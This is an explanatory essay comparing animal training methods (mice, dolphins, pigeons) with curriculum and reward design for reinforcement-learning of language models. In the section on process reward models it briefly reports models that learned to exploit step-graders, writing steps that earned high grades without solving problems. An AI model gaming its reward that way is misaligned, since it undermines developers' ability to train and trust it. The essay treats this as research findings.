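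Lee and colleagues also added random errors to the learning process. When the errors mainly affected the weighting of the components, students that had learned the components first did much better. When the errors in learning the components themselves were large, both methods failed.

The model leaves out extinction, which caused the trouble in Tong and colleagues' simulations. Its student changes only after a success, so a long run of failures takes time but doesn't reduce its skill. The model therefore can't predict whether an animal would lose its separate skills while struggling to combine them. It also assumes that the components are unrelated and that the trainer knows what they are. Lee and colleagues suspect that separate lessons would be even more useful if the components were related, since learning one would help with the next.

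### Mice that train themselves

Computers have trained laboratory animals for years, usually by following a fixed list of steps. HABITS, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS*, automates training to an unusual degree. Each mouse lives alone, sometimes for three months or more, in a cage that is also its training apparatus. It steps onto a small platform whenever it likes, hears sounds or sees lights, and answers by licking one of up to three spouts. The mouse gets water only by answering correctly, unless it has gone several hours without any, in which case the program gives it some for free. The equipment for each cage costs less than $100, and the team built more than a hundred cages.

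In the basic task, a mouse hears a low or a high tone, waits 1.2 seconds without licking, and then licks left for low or right for high. The program starts with easier versions, including one with a 0.2-second wait, and moves the mouse to harder ones as it improves. All ten mice that trained this way learned the task. Yu and colleagues compared them with six mice that trained in sessions of one to three hours a day.

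| | Living in the training cage | Daily sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trials to reach 75 per cent correct | 10,164 | 6,845 |
| Trials per day | 980 | 611 |
| Water per day | 1.65 ml | 0.97 ml |
| Body weight | Rose steadily | Fell sharply at first, stayed lower |

The mice living in the training cages needed about 50% more trials, but they did enough extra trials each day to finish slightly sooner. The averages imply that they took about ten days rather than eleven.

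Yu and colleagues call the second group "manual", but no human trainer decided what those mice should do next. People carried them to the same kind of cage, where the same program trained them through the same steps. The groups differed in how long they trained, how thirsty they were and how much people handled them. The mice in daily sessions left fewer trials unanswered. Yu and colleagues suggest that the limited time made them focus, though a thirsty mouse also has more reason to concentrate. The result is a good argument for letting mice train at home, where they stay healthier and need less of people's time, but it doesn't show whether a program can shape behaviour as well as a skilled trainer.

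Yu and colleagues also tested a method they call machine teaching, which chooses the next question for a mouse to answer. *Adaptive optimal training of animal behavior* (Bak, Choi and colleagues, 2016) had already shown in simulations that such a method could in theory speed up training considerably. In HABITS, the program continually fits a statistical model to the mouse's choices to estimate how much the mouse relies on the current sound and how much on irrelevant factors, such as the side it licked last or a general preference for the left. The program then picks the question that should bring the mouse closest to relying on the sound alone. For example, a mouse that favours the left spout gets more questions whose answer is on the right.

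The first test was a difficult memory task in which a mouse heard two series of clicks, half a second apart, and had to compare their speeds. All seven machine-taught mice learned it, as did five of the eight given questions in random order. With so few mice, all three failures could have fallen in the random group by chance about one time in eight. But the machine-taught mice also needed significantly fewer trials, which is stronger evidence. Although the program wasn't instructed to start with easy questions, it mostly did, and it made them harder over time, with an occasional hard one early on.

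On the simple task of telling a high tone from a low one, mice learned no faster with machine teaching than with random questions or an ordinary method of correcting a preference for one side. Machine teaching did reduce that preference during training. In a third experiment, mice had to respond to where a sound came from, then to its pitch, and then to its pitch with the answers reversed. The machine-taught mice learned faster only at the second stage, when they had to start ignoring the sound's location. Like teaching the parts first, machine teaching seems to help most when the learner is attending to the wrong thing.

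HABITS also produced a fuller record of failure than zoos usually do. Yu and colleagues' summary table lists 284 mice, of which 200 learned their tasks. None of the 20 mice that had to tell green light from blue succeeded, probably because mice see colours poorly. No rule based on success and failure alone could have fixed that. A program that sends a failing animal back a step would keep sending it back until someone noticed that the problem was the animal's eyes.

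### What nobody has tried on animals

Machine teaching chose the questions within a task. The researchers chose the steps leading up to it from experience, and Yu and colleagues didn't compare different rules for moving between those steps. Tong and colleagues propose an adaptive rule for this, but they have tried it only on simulated students. For future work with animals, they suggest a task in which mice run down a virtual corridor that gets longer as they improve. Training takes weeks or months, and researchers already use their own judgement to shorten the corridor when a mouse gets confused. Tong and colleagues also suggest a task in which animals pick out a target smell from a mixture, where the number of background smells is a ready-made scale of difficulty.

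Most tasks can be made harder in more than one way. Even the simulated scent trails could vary in length, curvature and the size of the gaps, and Tong and colleagues had to combine these into a single sequence of difficulty levels. Someone training a monkey can lengthen the session, bring the needle closer or change the room, and neither the adaptive rule nor the percentile schedule provides a way to choose among these.

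Going back to easier steps may also matter less for animals than for the simulated students. In the model, an extinguished action has lost its value, and the student must learn it again by the same slow process. Pryor's dolphins often recovered a spoiled behaviour in ten or fifteen minutes of easy steps, so they had evidently kept much of what they had learned. If mice are similar, an advance-only teacher might do less harm than it does in the simulations, and an occasional quick review might be enough. But an animal that keeps failing can become frightened or stop taking part, which the simulated student never does. An experiment could test this by training four groups of equally thirsty mice on the same task, one with the adaptive rule, one with a staircase, one with an advance-only program and one under an experienced trainer.

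## Choosing training problems for language models by success rate

Methods for choosing training tasks are much easier to compare on language models, the programs behind chatbots, than on mice, because each method can start from a copy of the same model. A language model first learns from a huge amount of text. Developers then train it by reinforcement on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions and logic puzzles. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward is sparse because the model receives only one number at the end of a long piece of reasoning.

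### What a model learns from a group of answers

In a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model answers each problem $G$ times, often 8 or 16. The program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group to get its "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

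Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

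GRPO resembles the percentile schedule in judging an attempt against the learner's own other attempts. But stays of different lengths can nearly always be ranked, whereas right-or-wrong answers often tie. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent. The chance that all are right is $p^G$ and the chance that all are wrong is $(1-p)^G$, which leaves

$$P(\text{mixed group}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

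If the model answers each problem eight times, a problem it solves 1 per cent of the time gives a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, only 8 per cent of the time. That figure rises to 34 per cent at a success rate of 5 per cent, and to 99 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem solved 99 per cent of the time is as unproductive as one solved 1 per cent of the time. The useful range is still wide, because 94 per cent of groups are mixed at a success rate of 30 per cent.

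Mixed groups also differ in how much they change the model. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the average absolute advantage as $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is greatest at a success rate of $p = 0.5$. The formula assumes a large group. With eight answers, the average is about 0.93 at a success rate of 50 per cent and 0.05 at 1 per cent, so a problem at 50 per cent gives about 18 times as much signal for the same number of attempts.

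Experiments give better reasons than theory for choosing problems that a model solves about half the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the distance between the current policy and the best policy for a problem is at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, where $p$ is the model's success rate and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the starting model. This claimed lower bound is greatest at $p = 0.5$, but a bigger change to the model isn't necessarily a better one. The bound is also only an approximation, and it is accurate only when $\beta$ is large. At $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ it is 0.125, while the paper's exact formula gives a distance of 0.120. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exact distance is greatest for problems the model solves about 10 per cent of the time.

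### Keeping problems in the middle

The simplest remedy is to discard problems that the model always solves or always fails, and draw more until the batch is full. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this dynamic sampling in *DAPO*, a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Their model answered each problem 16 times, and each batch contained 512 problems that passed this filter. When they added dynamic sampling, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 per cent. This was the last of five cumulative changes, so it might have helped less on its own. It required more answers per batch but fewer batches, and total training time hardly changed.

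Bae and colleagues tried stricter limits and also refilled each batch. They compared average scores on five sets of mathematics problems for a small model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its policy).

| Problems kept, by current success rate | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of them | 26.3 |
| All except those always failed | 24.9 |
| All except those always solved | 24.2 |
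| All except those always failed or always solved | 27.3 |
| Between 30 and 70 per cent | 30.1 |
| Between 40 and 60 per cent | 29.9 |

The narrower bands did best, although the narrowest can lengthen training because the model has to attempt many more problems to fill a batch. Scores fell in the second and third rows, which is odd because problems that the model always fails or always solves teach it very little, so removing one kind or the other should do little harm. Differences of a point or two may therefore be noise. The rise of nearly four points is more convincing, and a model with seven billion parameters also improved, from 39.6 to 41.8.

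AdaRFT, which Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, avoids generating answers only to throw them away. Another model attempts every problem 128 times beforehand, and the share of failures becomes a difficulty score from 0 to 100. Training starts with the easiest problems. After each batch the target difficulty $T$ moves according to the success rate $R$:

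$$T' = T + 50\tanh\big(2(R - 0.5)\big),$$

within the limits of the scale. A success rate of 75 per cent raises the target by 23 points and a rate of 25 per cent lowers it by the same amount. The next batch consists of the 1,024 problems closest to the new target.

A small mathematics model reached 41.1 per cent when AdaRFT chose its training problems from a collection with an even spread of difficulty, and 37.2 per cent when they were chosen at random. Raising the difficulty at a fixed pace did no better than random selection. Aiming for success rates of 20 or 80 per cent worked less well than aiming for 50. Each condition was run only once. The claim that AdaRFT can halve training time also does not count the 1.28 million attempts needed to estimate the difficulty of 10,000 problems. Training itself took only about 100 batches. Developers can reuse the difficulty estimates, and Shi and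 colleagues found that 40 attempts per problem gave fairly similar ones.

Chen and colleagues' method needs only rough difficulty levels. It keeps a running average of the size of the advantages at each level and draws more problems from the levels where the average is large. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, a small model trained this way solved 54 per cent of problems harder than any in its training, compared with 48 per cent after random selection. With a larger model, the two methods scored about the same (55.5 and 56.6 per cent).

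On long tasks, such as searching the web to answer a research question, agents often struggle to succeed at all. *LiteResearcher* (2026) gave a research agent eight attempts at each question before every stage of training and kept the questions it answered correctly one to seven times. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts the agent partway through a task, at a point from which it can already finish, and moves the starting point backwards along a successful example. This is close to the sea lion trainers' backward chaining. The larger model trained this way completed 96.1 per cent of tasks in a simulated household and 82.6 per cent in a simulated online shop, ahead of competing methods. The agent also received separate signals for reaching a solvable position and for finishing from it, so the figures reflect both changes.

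### When random order does as well

Several careful comparisons have found little or no benefit from choosing problems. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained small and medium-sized models on arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly, for instance by the number of solution steps. They trained some models on the problems from easy to hard and others in random order, for the same number of updates, then tested them on harder problems than any used in training. On arithmetic problems with eleven or more steps, one small model improved from 3 per cent to 27 per cent with random order and 28 per cent with easy-to-hard order. A larger one reached 87 per cent with either order. Hard-to-easy order also made little difference.

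Training in a fixed order can also do harm. Chen and colleagues' small model solved only 55 per cent of Countdown problems at its training levels after training from easy to hard, compared with 86 per cent after random selection. They blame the time it spent on problems that had become too easy. Forgetting the early levels could also have lowered the score, and the two explanations can't be separated because the score is an average over all the levels.

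The largest test is *DataFlex-RL*, by Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who ran 13 training set-ups 12 times each. Ordinary GRPO with random selection improved their model by 7.76 points. None of eight methods for selecting or reweighting answers was clearly better than that, and none of three methods for adjusting the mix of mathematics, logic and science clearly beat equal shares. In a separate check on nine set-ups, the ranking of the methods tended to reverse when Liang and colleagues switched from a broad set of tests to a mostly mathematical one. These results are a good reason to distrust small published gains, many of which rest on one or two runs and mathematics tests alone.

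However, it is weaker evidence against DAPO and the work of Bae and colleagues, because Liang and colleagues did not replace the problems they dropped. Their difficulty filter kept only problems with two or three right answers out of five. Under GRPO, the model would have learned almost nothing from problems with zero or five right answers anyway, so the filter's main effect was to remove useful problems with one or four. Refilling the batch requires more attempts but gives the model more useful problems per update, which may explain the benefit.

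Refilling has also had a bad result. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about 75 steps. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove a problem's correct answers and leave the wrong ones, but DAPO keeps or drops the whole group, so the experiment may have used a different filter. The number of mixed groups is also not a sufficient guide to accuracy. Across the methods compared in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), having fewer unmixed groups did not go with higher accuracy. A method that kept adapting its choice of problems beat random selection by about two points over two runs, while filtering once beforehand gained about one.

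Random order probably does well because GRPO already ignores most of the unsuitable problems. A random batch usually contains some problems of middling difficulty, and as the model improves, it begins to succeed on some attempts at problems it used to fail. Choosing problems then mainly saves computing time. It should matter more when suitable problems are scarce, and Shi and colleagues' results fit this. One of their models, trained only on very hard problems, received almost no reward for most of its training. AdaRFT's advantage was smallest, less than a point, when most problems in the collection were easy.

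When a GRPO model fails a problem eight times out of eight, it wastes computing time but is otherwise unchanged. Repeated failure can do more harm to an animal. In the simulations by Tong and colleagues, it weakened the steps that the student had already learned, and a real animal may also become frightened or walk away. Trainers seldom name a target success rate, but they seem to prefer one well above half, as in the macaque trainers' 20 calm repetitions. A model trained at 50 per cent still attempts every problem it is given. It also learns from its wrong answers, since training makes them less likely, while an animal that gets no fish may not be able to tell what it did wrong. The 50 per cent target is therefore a poor guide for animal trainers, and most of their caution is unnecessary with GRPO.

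### Going back to old problems

A schedule fixed in advance can't respond if a model's performance collapses, but AdaRFT gives the model easier problems as soon as its success rate drops below 50 per cent. Unlike Tong and colleagues' adaptive rule, this is a staircase, so a model that has slipped from 80 to 60 per cent still gets harder problems. Chen and colleagues' method has no explicit rule for retreating. But if the model starts to fail at a level it used to solve every time, its groups become mixed again, the advantages grow and the program draws more problems from that level. When Chen and colleagues trained one model on three kinds of puzzle at once, its Countdown performance collapsed midway under random selection and stayed stable under their method.

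Forgetting can also be gradual. A problem that the model always solves has no influence on training, but training on other problems keeps changing the model. *RLoop* (2025) tracks learning and forgetting and finds that forgetting begins to catch up as training goes on, so overall accuracy stops rising. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a small model trained with DAPO could still solve most of the problems it could solve before training. By step 300, though, it had forgotten how to solve more problems than it had learned to solve on five of six tests.

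Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tried regular review of solved problems. When the model solves problems on every attempt, their program puts a quarter of them into a queue. In every fifth batch, a tenth of the problems come from the queue. A problem leaves the queue if the model again solves it on every attempt, and otherwise goes to the back. Reviews make up about 2 per cent of training, yet the average score on eight tests rose from 60.3 to 64.1 with GRPO and from 61.0 to 64.5 with DAPO. Raising the share of reviews to 4 or 10 per cent brought no further gain.

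In 269 of 1,275 reviews, or 21 per cent, the model got some answers wrong on a problem it had previously solved every time. That figure alone doesn't prove forgetting, because a model that steadily solves a problem 97 per cent of the time would make at least one error in eight attempts about as often. A better test started from the same model and compared immediate with delayed review of the same problems. The longer the delay, from 5 steps to 10, 20 and 40, the further the model fell behind immediate review, which chance errors would not explain.

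Retraining a model on earlier problems can weaken what it learned later. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), researchers trained a model on one problem at a time. After it had moved on to later problems, it solved the first in only 11 of 16 attempts. Retraining on the first problem restored this to 16 of 16, but success on a family of problems related to the later ones fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. Pryor's dolphins apparently had no such losses when they went back to earlier steps. For a language model, it seems safer to mix a few old problems in with the new ones, as Qin and colleagues did. Atanassov and colleagues did the same with their robot's flat-ground jumps.

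## Dolphin training: the whistle signal and rewards for new behaviour

Under GRPO, a language model gets one reward for a whole page of reasoning, with nothing to indicate which line earned it. A dolphin has a similar problem when it makes the right jump on the far side of the pool. By the time it has swum back for its fish, it has done several other things, any of which might have earned it. Marine mammal trainers therefore blow a whistle at the moment the dolphin does what they want. They also carried out the best-known attempt to reward an animal for doing something new.

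### Varied rewards and a neutral pause

Kuczaj and Xitco doubt that fish matter as much as many trainers believe, since most marine mammals get their daily ration anyway. They describe a young killer whale that learned show and veterinary behaviours for six months without any food during sessions. Its trainers rewarded it with rubs, interaction and objects, and it learned as quickly as other whales. This is only one whale, and Kuczaj and Xitco don't expect the method to replace fish, because trainers struggle to make every session interesting enough.

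Trainers who use fish vary the reward, partly because animals come to expect a particular one. Shimozato, in *Learning, motivation, and social interaction in modern dolphin training*, reports that an energetic jump may earn more fish than a small movement, and that some correct responses earn only a rub or praise. Kuczaj and Xitco cite an experiment in which rats used to 22 food pellets at the end of a runway slowed down when the number fell to two, while rats used to two ran faster when it rose to 22. An animal whose reward keeps changing has less reason to be disappointed, though Shimozato warns that dolphins may lose motivation and precision if rewards become too rare or inconsistent. In GRPO, by contrast, unpredictable rewards would only add noise.

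When an animal makes a mistake, many trainers pause for two or three seconds, which they call the "least reinforcing scenario". The podcast ZooLogic (2020) names Chuck Tompkins and Ted Turner among the technique's originators and describes it as a rejection of the older practice of telling animals "no". According to the International Marine Animal Trainers Association's *Training and Behavioral Terms Glossary* (2004), the pause comes when a correct response would have earned a reward. It also cues the animal to stay calm and attentive.

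The pause may not stay neutral. According to the same glossary, a signal can become unpleasant if it means that no reward is coming, which seems true of a pause after every mistake. If the trainer then rewards the animal for waiting calmly, the animal may learn that making a mistake and waiting is another way to earn a fish. Repeated failure is a problem even when the trainer responds gently. Longreads quotes Samantha Berg, a former SeaWorld trainer, who said that trainers must keep asking whether a frustrated whale can still work through the problem. Kuczaj and Xitco wanted research on how many errors a marine mammal can make before it loses motivation.

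### Is the whistle a reward?

The whistle, called a bridge, marks the correct moment and signals that a reward is coming. Brando (2010), in *Advances in Husbandry Training in Marine Mammal Care Programs*, credits Keller Breland with introducing it to marine mammal training. Pryor and Chase (2014), in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, report that most trainers had settled on a whistle by 1963 because animals can hear it in air and under water. Trainers blow it during the behaviour because even short delays matter. Pryor and Chase cite a 1948 experiment as evidence that a half-second gap between response and reward can prevent most learning.

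The whistle may become a reward in itself because fish so often follow it. Animals will work hard for such signals. In a study that Kuczaj and Xitco describe, chimpanzees pressed a key 125 times for each token and needed 50 tokens to get any food, a total of 6,250 presses. Another explanation is that the whistle only makes the behaviour easier to remember when the fish arrives. In experiments that Pryor and Chase describe, rats chose between two alleys and received a delayed reward. They learned better if something brief and noticeable, such as a light or a burst of noise, immediately followed the choice. Rats don't normally work for bursts of noise, so the noise probably helped by marking the choice.

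Whether the whistle is only a marker or is itself a reward matters to a trainer who whistles for every correct jump but gives a fish for only one in three. If it is only a marker, the dolphin is rewarded for one correct jump in three, but if it is itself a reward, the dolphin is rewarded for all of them. Animals tend to persist longer without rewards if their earlier rewards were irregular, so a trainer counting on that effect may get less of it than planned if the whistle is a reward. Kuczaj and Xitco proposed comparing three schedules, one with the usual bridge, one with a signal that only marks, and one with no signal. When trainers give food after every whistle or click, as Pryor and Chase recommend, the two explanations predict much the same behaviour, so this kind of training can't show which is right.

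In two experiments with dogs, adding a bridging signal to food rewards did not speed up learning. *Clicker Increases Resistance to Extinction But Does Not Decrease Training Time of a Simple Operant Task in Domestic Dogs* (Smith and Davis, 2008) reports that basenjis learned to touch a traffic cone with their noses no faster with a clicker and food than with food alone, but the clicker-trained dogs took longer to give up once the food stopped. *Can Clicker Training Facilitate Conditioning in Dogs?* (Chiandetti and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching 51 dogs to open a plastic box, using a click and food, a spoken word and food, or food alone. The three groups learned equally well.

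These results give dog owners reason to doubt that clickers speed up training. They are weaker evidence about dolphins, because a dog touching a cone beside its trainer can get its food almost at once, which leaves little delay for the clicker to bridge. A fair test of the dolphin trainer's whistle would place the animal at the other end of the pool, where food takes longer to reach it.

A bridge can also have side effects. Kuczaj and Xitco mention a dolphin that heard an artificial whistle before each fish and began imitating it, although this earned nothing extra. The imitation did no harm, unlike the behaviour of raccoons that had learned to associate coins with food and would not let go of them.

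### Starting near the end and rewarding the steps

To teach a dolphin seven leaps in a row, a trainer first teaches one leap, then prompts another with a target pole and delays the whistle until the dolphin has done enough of them. For a sequence of different behaviours, the IMATA glossary helps explain how backward chaining can work: each link in a chain rewards the behaviour before it and cues the next. Once a sea lion has often earned fish by roaring at the edge of the pool, reaching the edge becomes rewarding, and the trainer can use that to teach the sea lion to swim there. In Tong and colleagues' equation for their simulated student, the value of the following step similarly acts as a reward for the step before it. Shimozato adds that when a single cue starts a whole sequence, the whistle may also signal the dolphin to move on to the next behaviour.

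Curricula that start near the goal are a close counterpart in machine learning. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot arm to put a ring on a peg by starting it with the ring almost in place. The program then found slightly harder starting positions by moving the arm randomly away from those it had mastered. It kept the positions from which the arm succeeded 10 to 90 per cent of the time, a wider band than Bae and colleagues preferred for mathematics problems. Du and colleagues' method for language model agents works on the same principle.

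Engineers can instead use a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of an agent's work rather than only the final answer. A high grade for a step resembles what IMATA calls an "intermediate bridge", a signal that the animal is doing well so far and should continue. Grading each step could help an agent that goes wrong on line nine of a calculation, because it would still get credit for the first eight lines.

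Step rewards have often caused trouble in practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek did not use them for its reasoning model because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, judging whether a given step is correct is also hard, and a model trained against a step-grader learns to exploit the grader (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

Part of the trouble comes from adding the grades together. Suppose a grader gives three steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with the low grade for an error, for a total of 2.0. If the agent adds two harmless but useless steps worth 0.9 each, the total rises to 3.8, although the error remains. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, scored a solution by its worst step, so the extra steps would leave the score at 0.2. When they trained models on sums, training collapsed almost immediately, and some models learned to write steps that earned high grades without solving the problem.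 Training with the worst-step rule matched the results of training with ordinary checks on final answers, in about 30 per cent as many training steps. Their best model also had its final answers checked on about a tenth of its training problems.

Step rewards can therefore save a lot of training, but the rule for combining them matters a great deal, and checking some of the final results still helps. Trainers have some protection against this problem because a whistle gets its value from fish. A dolphin that found a way to get whistles without fish would gradually stop working for them. An agent's step grades are part of its reward, so they keep their full value even if the agent never solves another problem.

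### The creative porpoise

In the mid-1960s, Karen Pryor and a fellow trainer at Sea Life Park decided that one of their shows had become too slick. Guddemi (2023) retells the story from Pryor's memoir in *The Creative Dolphin Climbs the Semiotic Scaffolding*. The trainers wanted to show audiences the first step in training a new behaviour, so they let a rough-toothed dolphin named Malia into the pool and gave her no cue. Malia was used to getting cues, and she slapped the water with her tail, as annoyed dolphins often do. The trainers gave her a fish for this, and she slapped her tail for the rest of the session.

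At the next show the trainers did not reward her tail slaps. Eventually she threw herself out of the water and landed on her side, and they rewarded that instead. They continued to ignore whatever they had rewarded at the previous show and wait for something else.

After three days and 14 shows, the trainers were running out of ordinary dolphin behaviour to reward. At the fifteenth, Malia picked up speed, rolled onto her back and coasted about 15 feet with her tail in the air. She did this a dozen times, going farther each time. When it earned nothing at the next show, she tried a few other things and then leapt backwards in an upside-down arc. Over the following weeks, according to Pryor and Chase, she swam in corkscrews and drew lines in the silt on the tank floor with her dorsal fin.

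Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist at the neighbouring research institute, thought Malia had learned something about the sessions as a whole, namely that each one required something new. He urged the trainers to repeat the experiment with proper records. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the repeat, and Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly published the results in 1969 as *The Creative Porpoise*.

The second animal was Hou, a young female of the same species who had never performed in shows. The trainer and another observer watched her from above the water, and a third observer watched through the glass wall of the tank. They all wore microphones, and a single tape recorded their comments along with the whistle. From the tape, the researchers logged events in 15-second intervals and drew up running totals for each session. LeVasseur's *Dolphin Mental Abilities* quotes their definition of a behaviour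 that could earn a reward: any movement that was not part of normal swimming and was large enough for at least two observers to report. Hou may have made smaller new movements, such as rolling her eyes in new ways, but these could not earn a reward.

Hou usually began each session with whatever had earned fish in the previous one. When that failed, she tended to circle the tank. In an early session, when ordinary leaping no longer earned fish, she leapt in front of the trainer, swam in a large circle and came back to leap again, 25 times in twelve and a half minutes. Then she stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool at the trainer's feet, and the trainer rewarded that.

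In session 15 Hou tried three old behaviours without success, went back to circling, and then slapped her tail. This earned a fish, and she did it 17 times, all over the tank. Session 16 began ten minutes later. Hou seemed excited and offered twisting leaps and somersaults instead of just repeating the tail slap. She performed eight kinds of behaviour in that session, four of them new, including a mid-air flip that she did 44 times. New behaviour kept appearing in later sessions. The researchers stopped after 32 sessions, partly because her leaps had become too complicated for the observers to tell apart and describe.

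The trainers had not followed the rule strictly. They sometimes rewarded old behaviours again, and they shaped a few behaviours when Hou got stuck. They also gave her fish she had not earned, without the whistle, to keep her cooperating. Guddemi quotes Bateson's complaint that the trainer would not stop giving this unearned fish. She had told him she would lose the porpoise otherwise.

LeVasseur objects that the shaping confused Hou. He also says that some of it took place early on, before she had any difficulty, so that the Navy could film her. As evidence, he says that Malia solved the task in 15 sessions and Hou in 33. But Hou's experiment ended around session 33, and her behaviour changed in session 16, so by the same measure the two dolphins were almost equally fast. The shaping still makes it hard to know why Hou changed, because it may have helped, hindered or made no difference.

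### What did the fish reinforce?

Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, argues that the original report does not clearly support the claim that trainers can reinforce novelty itself, though many textbooks cite the experiment as proof of it. The simplest alternative explanation is extinction, in which an animal whose usual behaviour stops earning rewards tries other things, some of which will be new.

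*Variability as an Operant?*, a second paper by Holth that year, describes a test with four rats. Each rat could press three levers or poke its nose into a hole, but an action earned water only if the rat had done the other three since last doing it. The rats learned to go through the four actions in turn and earned water nearly every time. The researchers then hung a chain from the ceiling. In the example Holth describes, the rat pulled it almost immediately and got water. It then pulled the chain several more times and moved on only as chain-pulling went into extinction. If the reward had strengthened novelty, the rat should have tried something else after the first pull.

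The dolphins did much the same. The rule required a change only between sessions, so Malia could earn fish repeatedly for one trick within a show, and she coasted on her back a dozen times. Holth also notes that extinction gets faster with practice. A dolphin that has been through it 15 times may abandon an unrewarded behaviour sooner than it did at first, and so try more things in a session without understanding that the trainer wants something new.

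Session 16 is harder to explain on Holth's account. Hou had earned fish for tail slaps only ten minutes earlier, so she should have started with them and tried other behaviours once they stopped earning fish. This is some evidence that she had learned to expect the rule to change, but it comes from one session with one dolphin, after a good deal of help from the trainers.

Laboratory researchers have studied the same question with sequences of pecks. A pigeon might have to peck two keys four times, in an order different from its last two sequences. There are 16 possible orders, so a bird pecking at random would succeed about 88 per cent of the time:

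$$\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^2 \approx 0.88.$$

*A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (Nergaard and Holth, 2020) describes an experiment that rewarded pigeons for varying their sequences of pecks. The birds succeeded less than 32 per cent of the time when they could peck freely, but about 75 per cent of the time when they had to wait two seconds after each peck. This is odd if the birds were learning to vary, because the wait delays the reward for most of the sequence, and delay usually makes learning harder. Other researchers, led by Allen Neuringer, explain such results by an inborn ability to behave randomly, which rewards can switch on and memory of earlier pecks only disrupts. Nergaard and Holth instead think that many separate responses are moving in and out of extinction.

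Both sides agree that animals vary their behaviour more when rewards depend on variety. For a trainer, the important difference is how much the animal has to fail. The animal must keep failing if extinction produces the new behaviour, but most of the failure comes at the beginning if animals can learn that the trainer wants something different. Pryor and Chase accept that withholding rewards produces variety, but warn that it is unpleasant and can make an animal give up. They suggest giving the animal a strange object and rewarding, in quick succession, anything it does with the object, such as sniffing it, climbing on it or crawling underneath.

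### "Do something different"

Trainers later taught three male bottlenose dolphins a signal that meant they should do something they had not yet done in that session (Kuczaj and Eskelinen, 2014, *The “Creative Dolphin” Revisited*). The behaviour could be a trick they already knew. The dolphins took 69, 69 and 74 sessions to reach the criterion of at least three different behaviours, without a repeat, in each of four consecutive sessions.

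Each test continued until the dolphin repeated itself or the trainer stopped.

| Dolphin | Tests | Failed at the first request to change | Average number of different behaviours | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | 59 | 3 | 9.6 | 24 |
| Alfonz | 54 | 3 | 7.2 | 15 |
| Kimbit | 48 | 3 | 5 to 6 | 15 |

The dolphins failed to switch behaviours at the first opportunity in only nine of 161 tests. They switched straight after a success, so extinction during the test can't explain the change. They had evidently learned not to repeat themselves. This is compatible with Holth's account, since he thinks children learn in a similar way not to tell the same audience the same joke twice. But a dolphin can avoid repeating itself without inventing anything, and Kuczaj and Eskelinen call the task more a test of memory than of creativity.

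The dolphins also found easy ways to vary their behaviour, such as adding to what they had just done. One might make a sound, then make the sound while swimming in a circle, then do both while spitting. Alfonz built up behaviours like this about a quarter of the time. But all three also produced some behaviours that trainers had never rewarded, Leo the most and Kimbit the fewest.

Yeater, Dudzinski and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Is Both Creative*, tested 12 dolphins in Honduras, the largest group of bottlenose dolphins tested this way so far. A dolphin could not get credit for a chain that began with a behaviour it had already used, but several still invented behaviours. Dolphins with less experience of the task performed fewer different behaviours, which suggests that practice helps, but nobody had kept systematic records of their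 earlier training. Van Steyn, Koepke and Reiss (2019), in *An Analysis of Innovate Training in Bottlenose Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)*, also saw new behaviour in two dolphins whose trainers required only that each response be different. Hill, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Killer whale innovation*, extended the method to killer whales.

A trainer who wants new behaviour may not need to define newness, only to reward differences and wait for the animal to run out of familiar options. The animal may also find an option the trainer had not considered. Pryor and Chase describe budgerigars that earned food from a computer whenever they made a call sufficiently unlike their last few. One bird met the requirement by pecking the wall. Pryor and Chase count this as evidence of real novelty. The behaviour was certainly new, but an engineer would call it reward hacking because the computer was supposed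 to reward calls.

### Paying agents for novelty

Engineers add novelty rewards when the task's own reward is so sparse that an agent would otherwise wander about near its starting point. A common version pays the agent for reaching a situation $s$ according to how often it has been there before:

$$r_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits, including the present one, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. If $\beta$ is 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The bonus shrinks with every repetition, whereas Malia could earn full pay for the same trick until the end of the show. The agent is therefore under steadier pressure to move on, and it has no trainer to frustrate it.

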